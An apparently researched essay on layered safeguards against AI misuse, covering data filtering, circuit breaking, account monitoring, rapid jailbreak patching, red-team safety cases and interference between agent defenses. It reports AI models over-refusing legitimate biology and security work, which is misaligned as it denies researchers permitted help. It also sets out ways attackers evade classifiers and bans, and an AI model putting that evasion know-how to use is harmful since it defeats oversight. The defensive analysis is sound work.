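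Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. A document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. Models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject would not recognize what to refuse.

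A later experiment, reported in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is less encouraging. It also removed medical documents and measured how much fine-tuning would undo the effect. A filtered model with 1 billion weights was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, one for every 200,000 tokens of pretraining, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. *DETER* also tested suppression, in which pretraining regularly includes a step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. This raised the number of tokens needed to 2.1 million, still only about one for every 10,000 tokens of pretraining. Performance on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, fell slightly more than with filtering alone.

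These results may conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi's count depends on how well models predict medical text, which may improve once a model picks up the vocabulary and style. But the range is too wide to treat 300 million tokens as the number generally needed to undo a filter.

Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain its weights, so the more important limit of filtering for them is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web might therefore recover some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, the user could find it without the model.

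The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. It stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, but further fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid it, while filtering was unaffected. The two safeguards therefore failed under different conditions, and combining them worked better than using either alone against several attacks. No combination stopped an attacker who could both retrain the weights and supply the missing information.

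Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can access only for trusted users. Developers of biological models already use filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Several leading AI companies had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had described precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

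### Watching accounts and checking identities

A user's history can show patterns that no single exchange does. Suppose a weak warning sign appears in 5% of a dangerous user's requests and 0.5% of an honest user's. Blocking only the requests that show the sign would miss 95% of the dangerous user's requests. But if the provider reviews every account that shows the sign at least five times in 200 requests, it will review about 97% of dangerous accounts and 0.35% of honest ones, assuming the signs appear independently. With a million honest accounts, the provider would still have to review about 3,500 of them, and an attacker can avoid review by spreading requests over several accounts.

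Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes monitoring that runs after the conversation, with slower and more accurate classifiers than a live check can use. The company can use this monitoring to find a jailbreak that got past everything else.

In September 2026, Anthropic published some results of such a search. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company examined 30 days of activity and found about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning. It described five cases in detail, in which users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily, with no legal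 safeguard in place.

Checking a user's identity gives the provider information that a prompt cannot change. Under its 2025 system, Anthropic exempted organizations from some classifier actions after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring them and could switch the classifiers back on. OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI at first limited the model to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, and planned to give trusted users in its Daybreak program broader access later.

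Verified access lets a provider be stricter with everyone else, because the researchers who most need an exception can apply for one. But each exempt account has one fewer layer, which makes its login more valuable to a thief. Anthropic hires outside firms to look for leaked credentials, especially those of exempt organizations.

### Repairing a hole quickly

Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak removes a known joint miss, and doing so quickly limits how many people can use it. Suppose new public jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each works for *T* days before the provider blocks it. The share of time in which at least one works is

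$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If new jailbreaks arrive at random, averaging one a month, at least one is available 28% of the time if each lasts ten days and 10% of the time if each lasts three. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak of its biology safeguards to be available at most about one day in every five to ten.

To test rapid retraining, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty and split them by date. A language model wrote many variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

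The retrained classifier also flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology would reduce this. The later attacks came from the same bounty as the earlier ones, so they probably resembled them more than attacks from unrelated people would. Anthropic reports a smaller benefit against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

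Responding quickly doesn't help against a jailbreak the provider hasn't heard of. Anthropic therefore pays for reports and watches public forums and black markets, but someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody may keep using it until monitoring detects it.

### Should the layers be connected?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest connecting the model and its classifiers more closely, for example by training the guarded model to resist requests to disguise its answers. A text classifier can judge only what it can interpret. If the model does not disguise its answers, an attacker has to get a plainly dangerous answer past the classifier.

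Refusing requests for hard-to-read answers should make the layers complement each other. The model would only need to recognize that the user wants such an answer, not that the subject is dangerous, so this could help when the model has misjudged the request. The model would probably also refuse some harmless requests for puzzles, ciphers or unusual data formats.

The other proposal is to feed the classifier's signals into sampling, the step in which the model chooses each token. Anthropic also lists this as a promising direction. Scores too low to justify blocking an answer currently have no effect, but under this proposal they could make the model more cautious.

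The objection to letting the classifier's score influence the model is that it gives the layers more in common. If a low score could make the model more willing to help, any attack that produced a falsely low score would weaken refusal too. The developer could avoid this by ensuring that the score can only raise the chance of refusal on any given request. But the score would then have no effect when it is low, which is when the model's own judgment matters most.

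Training could also undo this protection. A model trained with the signal always present might depend on it and refuse less when the score is low, as the supervising doctor in Nottingham relied on earlier checks. A developer could test for this by switching off the signal and measuring how often the model refuses. Cunningham and colleagues present both proposals as future work and have not tested either.

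OpenAI already connects its layers in a simpler way. For higher-risk accounts, GPT-6 Astra refuses more strictly and OpenAI's monitoring systems read more context. This strengthens both layers, but they depend on the same assessment of the account, so an attacker whose account looks ordinary faces the less strict version of each.

### Refusals, computing and interference

Anthropic's added refusals on real traffic fell from 0.38% of requests in 2025 to 0.05% in the 2026 system, or from 3,800 per million requests to 500. Anthropic measured the newer figure in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting what users received.

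The new design doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 730 requests per million, and two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

| Design | Computing cost, with separate classifiers as 100 | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 |
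| One exchange classifier | 150 | 380 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 360 |
| Production system, with an activation probe | 3.5 | 500 |

The savings in computing are much clearer. The production system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier, and less than one twenty-fifth as much as the separate classifiers. An extra layer that once would have needed too much computing may now be practical.

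An average of 500 refusals per million requests can still be a serious problem for some users. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, 5% of biology requests would fail. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a researcher describes asking several models, with a colleague, how a chemical treatment helps to separate human cells from microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the subject, gave the answers from the two best open models 85% and the one from Opus 5 75%. This was one question with one judge, but it shows how a refusal can send a legitimate researcher to a model that no provider monitors.

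Security researchers face similar obstacles. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted. It said they could interrupt defensive work, including some tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, but didn't say how often.

Layers can also interfere with each other. The seven safeguards around Vicuna together refused harmless requests that none had refused separately. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with AI agents. An agent that completed 80% of 40 harmless tasks without defenses completed 5% with one stack of four defenses. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to interference between defenses. For example, one defense reworded or removed text that a later one needed to approve an action. Repairing how the defenses passed text to each other raised the success rate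 only to 35%. These defenses protect agents from instructions hidden in outside content, not from their own users, but the same problem could affect any safeguard that changes text before another one processes it.

### What safety arguments assume about independence

Developers often cite defense in depth without saying how independent their layers' failures are. Dung and Mai illustrate how much this can matter with an example of five techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" but warns that defense in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself.

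In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked for layers "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". Its published safety argument doesn't give a joint miss rate to show that the layers achieve this, or multiply their separate miss rates to estimate one. Anthropic notes that public jailbreaks can already get past refusal in most models, and relies mainly on how hard the classifiers are to beat and how quickly the company can respond. This argument is cautious because it holds even if trained refusal adds nothing, but it also gives the company little reason to measure how much refusal helps.

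Anthropic has since replaced that policy. Under its newer *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes Risk Reports and aims to have outside experts review them. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI concludes that its layers sufficiently reduce the risk, but it does not discuss whether they fail together.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could avoid assuming that the layers fail independently. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to attack the model and classifiers together and records how many dangerous requests each member gets answered over time. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would be willing to spend that long. The developer doesn't have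 to calculate how correlated the layers' failures are, because if the layers share a weakness, a red team that finds it will get through sooner.

The method still needs a red team at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues evaluate some safeguards separately, such as account bans. Constantly banning the red team's accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer tells members when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to the time spent on the attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 hours of searching and would trigger six bans, and each new account takes five hours to get. The developer would count the attack as taking 60 hours. That total would be too high for an attacker who already has a supply of accounts, or who can practice on another model and use only the finished attack.
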